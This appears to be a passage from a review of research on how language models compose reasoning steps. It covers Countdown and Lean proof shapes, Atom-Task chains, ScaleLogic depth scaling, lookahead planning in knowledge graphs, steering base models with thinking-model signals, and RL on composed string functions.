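Park and colleagues looked for the same preference in mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Some Lean commands split a goal into two, for example when proving "A if and only if B" requires a proof in each direction. The researchers called a proof left-heavy if at least 60% of its steps went into the first part and right-heavy if at most 40% did.

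In a sample of the fine-tuning data for Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model that writes such proofs, 35% of the proofs that began with a split were right-heavy and 51% were balanced. On 100 problems chosen to match these proportions, 29% of the proofs written by the finished model, which had also gone through RL, were right-heavy and 56% were balanced. On a separate set of problems, whose human-written proofs fell about equally into the three shapes, only 13% of the model's proofs were right-heavy.

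These shifts agree with the Countdown results but are weak evidence for the same cause. Park and colleagues had no access to the model from before RL, so they compared its output with its training data, and a model's output can differ from its training data for many reasons. The choice also differs from the one in Countdown, where whether "8 ÷" is right depends on what follows. In a proof of "A if and only if B", the statement determines the two parts, and splitting it is sensible whichever part is longer.

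### Following a list of operations

When a task specifies the order of the steps, the model doesn't have to look ahead. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, tested this case with Atom-Task, a benchmark that uses strings of six Greek letters and five operations: reverse, substitute, duplicate, deduplicate and rotate. The model receives a string and an ordered list of operations to apply to it. In the solutions they used for supervised fine-tuning, each step states the current string, the result of the next operation and the remaining operations.

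They trained copies of Qwen3-4B on different mixtures of chain lengths, with about 5,000 operations in each mixture. One copy was trained only on single operations and another only on chains of three. A third was trained on chains of three and five, but each five-step chain used at most two different operations. The last two columns give the results when both the training solutions and the model's answers left out the written steps.

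| Training data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps | 3 steps, answer only | 9 steps, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% | 10.9% | 0.7% |
| Chains of 3 | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% | 75.9% | 5.1% |
| Chains of 3 and 5 | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% | 51.0% | 5.7% |

A model that had never seen a chain in training solved 92% of the three-step chains. Qu's models could not do this with F and G. Those models were small and the tasks differ, which could explain some of the contrast, but the format of the solutions probably contributes too. Each step restates the string and the remaining operations, so the model can treat the next step almost as a new single-step problem.

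Training on chains still made a large difference as the chains grew. If the copy trained on single operations had made independent errors at a constant rate, its 92% on three steps would imply about 77% on nine, but it got 22%. Its training data presumably included no lists with several operations left to do, and a nine-step chain starts with eight more operations than its training examples had. Duplicating letters also makes strings longer, so later steps may have had harder inputs. Training on a modest number of three-step chains removed most of the shortfall, and adding repetitive five-step chains raised the score on nine steps to 90%.

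Liang and colleagues also tested new arrangements of operations. For each operation, they made a training set of single operations and chains of three and five steps, in which that operation appeared alone but never inside a chain, much as Lake and Baroni had done with "jump". Accuracy on nine-step test chains ranged from 67% when the training chains lacked duplication to 87% when they lacked reversal. Lake and Baroni's networks failed almost completely on their version of the test, but those networks had no pre-training and no written steps. The written steps clearly matter in Atom-Task, since the models that answered directly got between 2% and 10% of the nine-step chains right.

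To find out which part of the written steps helped, they removed the current string and the list of remaining operations from the start of each later step. The model then had to retrieve this information from elsewhere in the text. Average accuracy barely changed on three-step chains but fell from 85% to 68% on seven-step chains. Keeping track of one's place in a known plan is therefore a separate difficulty that grows with the length of the chain.

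A bound on the error of a chain supports the case for training on single steps, under a condition that will be familiar from He and colleagues. Suppose the model always writes its most probable token. It can only write a wrong token if it gave the right one a probability of at most one half. The usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the right token's probability, is then at least ln 2. If a step has *k* tokens, a wrong step has an average loss of at least (ln 2)/*k*, so the probability of a wrong step is at most *k*/ln 2 times its expected loss. Adding this up over *T* steps gives

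expected loss on the final answer ≤ (Bk / ln 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

where R₁ to R_T are the expected losses at each step and *B* is the largest loss possible. Nothing on the right-hand side requires training on whole chains. But the bound measures each R on the inputs that correct chains produce, and if the training inputs differ, Liang and colleagues have to add a further term for the difference. That is the condition that single operations with one-item lists fail to meet. The theory covers supervised training only, so it doesn't bear directly on the RL results from Countdown.

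### Deeper proofs and richer logic

Countdown varies arrangement at a fixed length, and Atom-Task mostly varies length. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) varies both in a set of logic problems called ScaleLogic. The model reads facts, rules and several candidate conclusions, and has to pick the only conclusion that follows. For example, if Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, every furry vertebrate is a mammal, and no mammal is a bird, then Alice is not a bird.

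A program builds a proof for each candidate by working backwards from the conclusion. It adds the statements needed to derive the conclusion, then the statements needed to derive those, and stops at a chosen depth. It then breaks all but one of the proofs by removing or altering one fact or rule in each. Since the broken proofs otherwise look just like the intact one, the model cannot easily find the answer without following the reasoning. Made-up words replace "mammal" and "bird" so that the model cannot rely on general knowledge.

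The other setting is how much the logic can express. The simplest version has only if-then rules with one condition. Four further versions add "and", "not", "or" and "for all", one at a time. With "and", the model has to establish two things separately before it can apply a rule, so the proof branches.

Wang and colleagues counted how many steps of RL a model needed to reach 90% accuracy at each depth. The number followed a power law,

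training steps ∝ depth^γ

with an exponent γ of 1.05 for plain if-then rules, rising with each addition to 2.60 for the full logic. Doubling the depth therefore roughly doubled the training needed for the simplest proofs, and multiplied it by about six for the most complex. The fit was very close in all five versions, and the power law also held for other RL methods and models.

The amount of training needed did not shoot up at any depth tested, as it would have if RL had reached a limit there. Wang and colleagues conclude that models' trouble with long reasoning is not built into their architecture and that better training could address it. That is reasonable for these depths, but a smooth curve over a limited range is weak evidence about much deeper proofs. The experiment also measures how much training a model needs to learn a given depth by practising it, not how well it generalises to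 depths it has not practised.

Richer logic may raise the exponent because it requires new kinds of steps and arrangements, but also because it can put more steps into a proof of the same depth. A chain of plain if-then rules five levels deep has five steps. If every rule had two conditions that each needed a proof, five levels would take 31. Some of the rise could therefore come from longer proofs. Comparing versions with equal numbers of steps, as Park and colleagues did in Countdown, would separate the two causes.

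Training on the full logic also raised the average score on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning by up to 10.66 percentage points. Gains from the simpler versions levelled off early, while those from the full version kept growing with more training. As with the Countdown model that did worse on long puzzles after training on half of the patterns, a greater variety of structures helped these models more than extra practice on the same few.

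### Short-sighted first moves

In both Countdown and ScaleLogic the model must decide which steps are worth taking, but neither experiment isolates that decision. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) isolates it by keeping the model and the task the same and changing only how an agent picks its next move. The main task is answering questions from a knowledge graph, a network in which named links such as "directed by" connect people, places and things. The agent starts at an entity in the question and follows links until it reaches the answer. The part of the graph it sees always contains a correct route.

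The paper that introduced FLARE compares it with three other ways of choosing which link to follow. The *single-step* agent follows the link with the highest relevance score at the current step. *Beam search* keeps the eight partial routes with the highest total relevance scores. *Lookahead* tries out each link two moves deep before choosing. *FLARE* simulates 16 routes up to three moves deep, has a language model judge each route as a whole, and credits the result to the moves that led there. It then makes one move and plans again.

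A *myopic trap* is a first move that scores among the best at the time but, compared with an available alternative, makes the answer unreachable or the path to it much longer. Multiplying 8 by 3 in the puzzle with target 24 would be an example. The table averages results over three sets of questions, except in the last column, which covers only the set with the most complex questions and averages results over four models and two agent designs.

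| Way of choosing | Falls into a trap on the first move | First error (average move) | Recovers after the first error | Accuracy on ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

Beam search keeps more routes open, but it fell into traps on the first move more often than the single-step agent because it ranks routes by the same scores that make the traps attractive. Looking two moves ahead more than halved the rate of falling into traps. When Wang, Wu and colleagues forced every agent to make a correct first move, the agents performed about equally, and when the forced first move led into a trap, all of them failed. Most of the differences in accuracy therefore came from the first move.

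They also prove that choosing by immediate scores can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose one of two moves has the higher score but leads nowhere, and the other leads to a large reward on the following move. An agent that looks only at immediate scores takes the first and gets nothing, however large the reward. Beam search fails in the same way if high-scoring dead ends outnumber the routes it can keep. An agent that looks one move further ahead succeeds, but it can still fail in other cases where the reward lies just beyond the depth it searches.

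The proof is simple and correct, but its relevance depends on Wang, Wu and colleagues' definition of reasoning as choosing moves by their immediate scores. That definition doesn't cover a model that looks ahead in words, for example by writing "if I multiply 8 by 3, the other two numbers are left over" before choosing an operation. A high score for the next move can also reflect its later consequences, since RL rewards the final outcome and can make moves with good consequences more likely.

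The paper's own results give some support to this objection. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent must find and use objects through text commands, an agent that reasoned briefly before each action succeeded in 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. A policy trained with RL to think before it acts reached 77.4% without any outside search. The 0.4-point difference amounts to less than one of the 200 test tasks. Explicit search clearly helps agents that lack foresight, but a trained model can apparently learn much of the same foresight and use it in its own reasoning.

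### Whether planning ahead is part of composition

If composition means selecting, ordering and connecting primitives, it includes planning ahead, because a good selection depends on the steps that follow. By this definition, a model that can divide and subtract but never tries dividing 8 by a fraction fails to compose. If we treated planning as a separate ability, composition would mean only connecting steps in a given order.

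In practice, though, the two parts, connecting steps and choosing them, can fail independently. Atom-Task requires no planning, yet the models still lost accuracy when the written steps no longer repeated the state. In the knowledge graph, a short-sighted agent given a correct first move performed as well as one that searched ahead, so its main weakness was in choosing steps. A single composition score does not distinguish these two weaknesses, which need different remedies. Clearer records of intermediate results would help a model connect steps, but would not help it recognize that "8 ÷" is a promising start.

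A tester could use the four-number Countdown puzzles to check whether planning is what makes right-heavy puzzles harder. The tester could give the model the canonical pattern and ask it only to place the numbers, or give it just the root operation and the numbers that belong on each side. If right-heavy puzzles then became as easy as left-heavy ones, the difficulty would lie in planning. If they stayed harder, the model would also have trouble carrying out the nested calculation.

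## Knowing which step to take, and when

Before RL, Park and colleagues' smallest Countdown model could already write the pattern A ÷ B + C but rarely used it to solve the puzzles that needed it. Some researchers think that pretraining generally teaches models reasoning steps, such as splitting a problem into parts or checking a result, and that later training mostly teaches them when to take those steps.

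Being able to take a step and knowing when to take it are separate abilities. A model can backtrack if it drops its current approach and competently tries another when something prompts it to, and it knows when to backtrack if it does so mainly when the current approach is failing. The claim that models know how but not when is close to the claim that composition is the bottleneck, because selecting the next step is part of composition. Much of the evidence for the first claim comes from experiments on models' internal activations. These experiments compare a *base model*, which has had only pretraining, with a *thinking model*, which developers have trained further to write out its reasoning before it answers.

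### Building a hybrid of two models

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used two tools to try to make a base model perform like a thinking model without changing its weights.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a fixed set of directions, using only a few of them for each input. This restriction encourages each direction to stand for something that recurs in the data. Researchers then name a direction by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

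A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that an experimenter adds to the activations at one layer while the model generates text. Lippl and colleagues used this method to induce a nearest-neighbour step.

To get a list of moves, Venhoff and colleagues gave each thinking model about 12,000 exam questions from many subjects and averaged its activations over each sentence it wrote. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these averages, and the versions they finally used had only 5 to 15 directions. OpenAI's o4-mini then read sample sentences for each direction and named the move they seemed to share.

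The lists are uneven. The smallest RL-trained model's ten categories include arithmetic and announcing an answer, but also "legal findings and conclusions", which is more a subject than a way of reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) raises the concern that such directions may respond to words like "Wait" and "But" instead of the reasoning around them. Still, when a person named 15 of the categories without seeing o4-mini's names, 14 of the person's names at least partly matched o4-mini's.

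Next, Venhoff and colleagues fitted one vector per category in the base model. They ran the thinking model's answers through the base model and marked each token where the base model gave a different token a higher probability. The autoencoder assigned each marked position to a category. They adjusted that category's vector to make the thinking model's token more likely in the base model. At the same time, they fitted a small network that sets how strongly to add the vector at each position.

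When the hybrid answers a new question, the base model generates the text while the thinking model processes the same text. If both models rank the same next token highest, the hybrid outputs it. If they differ, the autoencoder classifies the thinking model's activations by picking the most active category, and the program adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. The base model then chooses the token. On one problem that the base model got wrong, the hybrid first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried specific values and reached the correct answer, 17.

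### How much of the gap the hybrid closed

Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of models. The four Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models had received RL directly after pretraining. The four R1-Distill models had learned by supervised fine-tuning to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B had received fine-tuning followed by RL. The share of the gap recovered is

(hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (thinking accuracy − base accuracy)

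GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH500 contains harder competition problems. The third set has 1,000 other problems from the same source as MATH500.

| Thinking model | MATH500 accuracy: base, hybrid, thinking | Gap recovered, GSM8K | Gap recovered, MATH500 | Gap recovered, third set | Tokens steered, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | 27.3, 36.2, 36.6 | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% | 5.9% |
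| ORZ-1.5B | 39.1, 55.2, 58.6 | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% | 4.9% |
| ORZ-7B | 63.9, 75.7, 87.6 | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% | 5.9% |
| ORZ-32B | 61.1, 81.8, 95.8 | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 66.5, 68.1, 93.4 | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% | 12.0% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 32.3, 33.1, 94.0 | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% | 12.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 63.4, 69.5, 97.0 | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 12.9% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 61.0, 66.4, 97.5 | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% | 23.4% |
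| QwQ-32B | 60.9, 66.3, 98.3 | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% | 22.7% |

The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average for the RL-trained models. For the two larger RL models, they recovered about 90% on GSM8K but only 49% to 60% on the harder sets. Venhoff and colleagues give an average of 11% for supervised fine-tuning, which matches the table only if QwQ is included. The average for the four distilled models alone is about 8%.

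Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL teaches a model to use moves it already has, because it reinforces the model's own attempts, whereas imitating a teacher can teach it new ones. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) also found a difference between the two methods in Qwen2.5-32B, where RL left the next-token probabilities nearly unchanged at 83% to 98% of positions and supervised fine-tuning changed them at many more positions than RL did. But all four RL models in the hybrid experiment come from one project, so that project's training recipe may explain some of the contrast. Venhoff and colleagues also concede that their method of fitting vectors may work less well for distilled models.

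They ran controls on the 1.5B and 32B RL pairs, where the complete hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500 combined. Choosing the category at random cut this to 20–28%. Replacing the fitted vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions also made the small model worse than its base, but still recovered 28% of the gap for the large one. So the vectors' direction and the choice of category clearly matter, and the position matters at least for the small model.

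### What the thinking model supplies

The vectors may give the base model abilities it didn't already have. Venhoff and colleagues fitted them to the thinking model's tokens, which is a small round of supervised training. They reply that a handful of vectors, added at a small share of positions, cannot contain enough information to produce correct answers.

However, small interventions can have large effects. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RL to adjust 13 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%. The hybrid for ORZ-1.5B has thousands of numbers in its vectors and nearly 800,000 in the network that sets their strength. Fitting the hybrid could therefore have added something despite its small size.

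Thirteen trained parameters cannot store the rules of arithmetic, so the rules must already have been in the model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the training may change only the style of the answers, perhaps by making them longer. Their results cover only mathematics, and Llama models improved much less than Qwen models when so few parameters were trained.

The prompt may also explain part of the gap, though none of the controls tests this. The base models and hybrids received only the question and the letter "A", while the thinking models were also instructed to reason step by step. Venhoff and colleagues left this instruction out so that any reasoning in the hybrids would come from the vectors, but as a result the base scores probably understate what the base models can do. Qwen2.5-32B scored about 69% on GSM8K, below the 7B model's 71.5% and the 14B model's 77.3%, and it is unlikely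 to be worse at grade-school arithmetic than the smaller models. The prompt is a less likely explanation for the contrast between RL and distillation, because the two 32B hybrids started from the same base model and prompt but reached 95.5% and 78.4% on GSM8K.

Another objection is that the classifier makes the hard decisions. It relies on the thinking model to follow the whole answer, detect where the base model is about to diverge, and indicate what kind of step should come next. This is consistent with the slogan, in which "when" is supposed to come from the thinking model. But a signal to check a result just after a mistake also shows that something may be wrong, and finding the mistake may be most of the difficulty.

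The classifier leaves the content of each step to the base model. In the ORZ-32B hybrid, the most common category on MATH500 was "performing calculations", at 37% of steered positions. A vector for calculating doesn't specify which numbers to use, so the base model still had to do some of the composing, by choosing the operation and applying it to the right earlier results.

The Qwen team tested the same idea without fitted vectors by having two models write each answer together. Base Qwen2.5-32B solved problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and an RL-trained version chose the token wherever their probabilities differed enough. With one RL version, replacing about 38 tokens per answer (4%) raised accuracy from 8% to 25%. With a stronger version, replacing 280 tokens (8%) raised it to 44%. Both mixtures matched the accuracy of their RL model. When the base model instead replaced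 5% to 10% of the tokens in the RL models' answers, accuracy fell back to about 8%.

Where the two models differed substantially, the RL model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. Numerals and operators dominated the positions where they agreed. These results are good evidence that the base model can do much of the calculation, but weaker evidence that RL taught only when to take each step, because the RL model chose the actual tokens, and 280 tokens are enough to state a plan.

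### A backtracking signal that the base model doesn't use

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, computed a vector from the base model's activations instead of fitting one to the thinking model's tokens. They had the thinking model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, solve 300 problems and used GPT-4o to mark the sentences where it backtracked. They then ran the same text through the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, averaged its activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, and subtracted its average activation across the text.

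Adding this vector to the distilled model reliably made it backtrack more. It worked about as well as a vector computed from the distilled model's own activations, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model's vector didn't point towards words such as "wait" in the model's output, so it didn't work simply by promoting them.

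Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed a representation the base model already had. That is a weaker claim than "knows how but not when". The base model has an internal signal related to backtracking, but steering it with the corresponding vector doesn't make it backtrack. If anything, the model registers something about when to backtrack but doesn't respond by doing so. Even this may be too strong, because the signal was present throughout the text and didn't reliably mark where backtracking occurred. The base model was also processing solutions written by the distilled model, so the vector may partly reflect signs of doubt already in the text.

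The result agrees with the hybrid experiment, which recovered almost none of the gap for the same two models. Distillation may really have taught this Llama model to backtrack. But Ward and colleagues studied only this pair, and they describe their result as an existence proof. They also measured backtracking by counting the words "wait" and "hmm". When they checked by hand, about 83% of the sentences with these words were backtracking, but the count doesn't show whether the backtracking helped solve the problem.

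### One vector at every token

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used RL to train steering vectors that started at zero, without changing the model's weights. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. All rows use random sampling except the second, where the untrained model always takes its most likely token.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
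|---|---|---|
| Untrained, sampled | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Untrained, most likely token | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| One vector, at a well-chosen layer | 40.1% | 24.7% |
| A vector at every layer | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| RL on all weights | 43.8% | 26.4% |

One vector recovered 87% of the RL gain for Qwen and 88% for Llama, measured from the untrained model under random sampling. But always taking the most likely token recovered 36% and 67% without any training, so RL worked here partly by making the models' choices less random. Measured from that higher baseline, one vector recovered 81% of the gain for Qwen and 65% for Llama.

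For Qwen, a vector at the last layer recovered about half of the gain, mostly by making the answer start with "To". When Sinii and colleagues put "To" at the start of the untrained model's answers, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points. Beginning an answer with a phrase like "To solve this" presumably leads the model to work through the problem. For Llama, the equivalent word was "Step", and the effect was smaller.

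These results fit poorly with the idea that RL mainly teaches timing. Sinii and colleagues add the same vector at every token, with no classifier to choose when, yet they recover most of the gain. The timing must come largely from the original network, whose later layers can respond to the same vector differently in different contexts. Before RL, the model may already be able to do much of the work of choosing when to take a step, as well as carrying it out, and lack only a general tendency to work carefully. This is compatible with Venhoff and colleagues' controls, because they fitted each vector to one kind of step, which can do harm in the wrong place, whereas Sinii and colleagues trained theirs to help when added everywhere.

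*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes a similar effect in Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without long reasoning. RL with long reasoning turned off improved accuracy largely by reactivating it. In Qwen3-8B, restoring a small part of the activations to their original values removed most of the gain. These models had already learned to reason at length, so the result shows that RL can switch on an existing way of reasoning, but not that pretraining alone provides it.

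### Making a move well

A model may take a step when triggered but carry it out badly. Venhoff and colleagues partly answer this objection by measuring whether final answers are correct, since the hybrids for the RL models could hardly have improved so much if their steps were usually wrong. But they don't score the steps separately, so checking, for example, could be unreliable while better calculations raise overall accuracy.

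Checking seems to be unreliable even in thinking models. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that QwQ often added a verification phase after its first answer. In the cases examined, it corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right ones to wrong. Fine-tuning on more reflection doesn't necessarily improve checking. In *First Try Matters* (2025), it mainly made the first answer more accurate, and including more examples of successful corrections did not make models better at correcting wrong answers.

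*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes between changes of approach that a model makes spontaneously and those an experimenter triggers. Spontaneous changes were rare and were associated with lower accuracy, perhaps partly because models change course when they are already in trouble. Triggered changes improved accuracy, especially when the model was uncertain. These results fit "knows how but not when" quite well, but the models had already been trained to reason. The pattern was the same at different stages of that training, which apparently had not taught them when to reconsider.

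### What "when" has to cover

The case for "knows how" is strongest for calculation and routine steps in RL-trained models on familiar kinds of math problems. It is much weaker for backtracking and for distilled models. "Not when" is harder to defend because it can mean that a model fails to start working step by step, chooses the wrong kind of step, or applies the right kind to the wrong earlier result. The experiments with "To" and with one constant vector suggest that RL can gain a lot just by getting the model to start working step by step, which requires no new skill at arranging steps.

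The larger RL hybrids left half of the gap open on hard problems, possibly because RL improved the steps themselves or because it taught choices too fine for 15 categories to express, such as which of two valid substitutions leads to a solution. GSM8K and MATH500 also don't control which combinations of steps a model has seen before, so even a hybrid that recovered the entire gap wouldn't show whether the base model could compose steps in a new way.

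## Whether composition can be learned from the parts

To test whether a model can learn to compose steps in a new way, experimenters have to know which steps and combinations it has already practised. Yuan and colleagues controlled this by inventing 25 string functions, teaching them to a model one at a time, and then comparing several ways of teaching it to combine them. Other researchers have studied the same question with different tasks and a different order of training, and some of their conclusions seem to contradict each other.

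### Single functions, then pairs

Most of the functions are simple, such as removing the vowels from a string, sorting its characters, rotating it or interlacing it with another string. Their names are uninformative, so *squeeze* appears to the model only as func_16.

In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received the definition of one function and a string of three to ten letters, and worked out the result in writing. Yuan and colleagues kept the correct solutions and deleted the definitions from the prompts, which left about 116,000 examples for fine-tuning. After this training, the model had to apply each function given only its name, such as func_16.

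In the second stage, the definitions stayed hidden. Yuan and colleagues divided the functions into two groups, let the model practise on one group and tested it on the other. The model had already learned all the functions in the test problems but had never practised combining any of them. The division is slightly less strict than it looks, because three pairs of functions do the same thing under different names. Two rotate a string, two repeat it and two interlace it with another.

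The table compares three versions of the second stage on the functions left out of it.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | about 30% |

RL on pairs also raised accuracy on combinations of four functions from about 1% to 15%, although the model had never practised combining more than two. Practice on pairs helped the model combine even functions it had never combined before, whereas more practice on single functions barely helped.

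The model fails on two-function problems more often than its single-function accuracy predicts, and the gap is even larger with three functions. At about 90% accuracy on single functions, it should solve about 73% (0.9³) of three-function problems, but after RL on single functions it solved almost none. Harder inputs may explain part of the gap, since *wrap* turns a five-letter word into 15 characters and the first-stage problems had at most ten letters, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

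The model trained on pairs also fell short. If it too was about 90% accurate on single functions, it should have solved 73% of the three-function problems, but it solved about 30%. A fairer prediction starts from its 64% accuracy on pairs, which corresponds to 80% per function and implies 51% on three functions and 41% on four. It solved about 30% and 15%. RL on pairs seems to have removed many of the failures beyond those expected from single-function errors on pairs, but fewer of them on longer chains.

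### How the mistakes changed

Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the answers to three-function problems by type of mistake. Without RL on pairs, the models ignored the composition in more than half of the cases, often by analysing one function and stopping, and misunderstood how the functions fitted together in more than 35%. Rejection fine-tuning on pairs left this pattern almost unchanged. After RL on pairs, the model never ignored the composition, and its most common mistake, at 55%, was a wrong result for a single function.

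One test problem removes the vowels from "htoek", doubles every remaining character and then alternates lower and upper case. The correct results of these steps are "htk", "hhttkk" and "hHtTkK". The model from the first stage only alternated the case of the original string and answered "hToEk". After RL on single functions, the model left out the doubling and answered "hTk". After RL on pairs of functions, it got the right answer, although it first doubled the letters of the original string, including the vowels, before correcting itself.

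The same example shows a weakness in the classification. In the first-stage model's answer, func_14 alternates the case, but func_14 actually doubles characters. The answer therefore got one function wrong as well as leaving others out, but the classifier counts a single-function error only when the model handles the composition correctly. As Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, the rise in such errors after RL on pairs comes partly from how the classifier counts them. Answers that ignore the composition also disappeared, which is better evidence that RL changed how the model composes.

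It also suggests why the trained model still fails on longer chains. If most of its remaining mistakes are wrong results for single functions, the cause may be the longer and stranger strings that earlier functions produce, rather than a failure to apply the functions in order. Testing each function separately on those strings would show whether they are the cause, but Yuan and colleagues don't report such a test.

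These results all come from one model with eight billion parameters. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar effect in four models and on ordinary mathematics. Each of its training problems joins two existing problems, so that the model needs a value from the first to solve the second. Each test problem joins three. The table compares RL on the joined pairs with RL on the original problems.

| Model size | RL on original problems | RL on joined pairs |
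|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8B | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14B | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30B | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Practice on pairs helped with longer chains at every size, but it also raised scores on standard mathematics tests, so some of the gain on three joined problems may come from solving each problem more reliably. The string functions separate skill at composition from skill at the parts more cleanly, because RL on single functions had already brought accuracy on the parts to about 90%.

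### From strings to Countdown

Collecting composed problems for every subject would be expensive, so Yuan and colleagues tested whether practice on one task helps with another. They gave some copies of the model an additional round of rejection fine-tuning on the basics of Countdown, but used only string functions for all of the RL.

A copy of the model that knew the basics of both string functions and Countdown but had received no RL solved about 17% of three-number Countdown problems. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RL that included pairs of string functions raised it to 35%. With four numbers, the copy that had practised pairs solved about 6%, while the others solved almost none. A copy that had practised pairs of string functions but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

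Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general ability to compose, which it can use in any task whose parts it knows. The gain is surprising because a string problem specifies which functions to apply and in what order, while in Countdown the model has to find the operations itself. The model may have carried over a broader habit, such as continuing to work until it has used every part of the problem, or going back to correct an intermediate result. Gandhi and colleagues found that such habits help models learn Countdown. RL on single functions is a good control for the effects of RL in general, but it does little to encourage habits that only help in problems with several steps.

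The complete failure without Countdown practice also has more than one possible explanation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could surely add and multiply before the experiment began, but after so much training on string problems, it may not have known how to play the game or may have failed to give its answer in the required form. The result shows that practice in composing strings cannot replace practice in Countdown, but not which part of the Countdown practice the model needed.

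### Skills that have to merge

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable experiment on competition-style mathematics. They wrote 40 problem templates, each built around one solution method. For each of seven pairs of methods, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on problems that required one method or the other, then tested it on problems that required both. Accuracy on the single-method problems rose strongly, but in almost every case the improvement did not carry over to the combined problems. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, showed the same pattern.

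Yuan and colleagues reply that this training never rewarded composition. Their own RL on single functions failed in the same way, and He and colleagues found the same asymmetry with data structures. On this view, Sun and colleagues showed that one kind of training data fails but left open what RL could do with composed problems.

The reply is right about the training data, but practice on pairs would not necessarily have solved the problem. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose test problems that a model cannot solve by applying one method and then the other. In one combination, the model practises finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials. The test asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4.

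The answer is x² + 1, and neither practised method gives it directly. The first polynomial's only real root is 1 and the second's are 2 and −2, so they share no real roots, and x² + 1 has none. The model has to extend the procedure for whole numbers to polynomials and then divide one polynomial by another. This is different from passing the output of one function to the next.

Sun and colleagues required that training cover each skill a test problem needs. Whether it did here depends on how finely one divides the solution into skills. If finding a greatest common divisor is one skill for any kind of object, the model had practised it. But if dividing polynomials by other polynomials is a separate skill, the model may have lacked that primitive, and its failure would be weak evidence about composition.

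### Learning the parts from chains

In the experiments described so far, models learned the parts before the chains. Kong and colleagues reversed this order to test whether a model can learn the parts from chains. They reused 24 of the string functions and added ten routing mechanisms. One mechanism sends the third step only the first step's output, and another sends it the outputs of both earlier steps. Two problems can therefore have different answers even if they use the same functions in the same order.

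One argument is that imitation and RL contribute different things. The solutions a model imitates contain all the functions and routing mechanisms, but only in fixed combinations. If one function always appears with the same routing, a model can reproduce the examples perfectly without learning to separate the two. RL samples varied attempts and rewards the correct ones, which can teach the model which choices matter.

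A short calculation shows how. Suppose a share *p* of a model's attempts at a problem contain some useful choice, such as sending an early result to the right step. Let *a* be the success rate of attempts that contain this choice, and *b* the success rate of the others. Among the successful attempts, the share that contain the choice is then higher than *p* by

p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If 10% of attempts contain the choice, and 50% of those succeed compared with 2% of the others, then 6.8% of all attempts succeed. About 74% of the successful attempts contain the choice, compared with 10% of all attempts, so reinforcing successful attempts makes the choice more common. This works only if the model already makes the choice sometimes and the choice improves its chances of success.

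Kong and colleagues also prove that familiar parts fit together in a new problem if, roughly, training included a compatible example of every local connection the problem requires. Practice on isolated functions contains no connections between functions, so the theorem does not show that such practice generalises to chains. The proof also assumes that the model has already separated the parts correctly. Whether a real language model meets these conditions has to be tested empirically.

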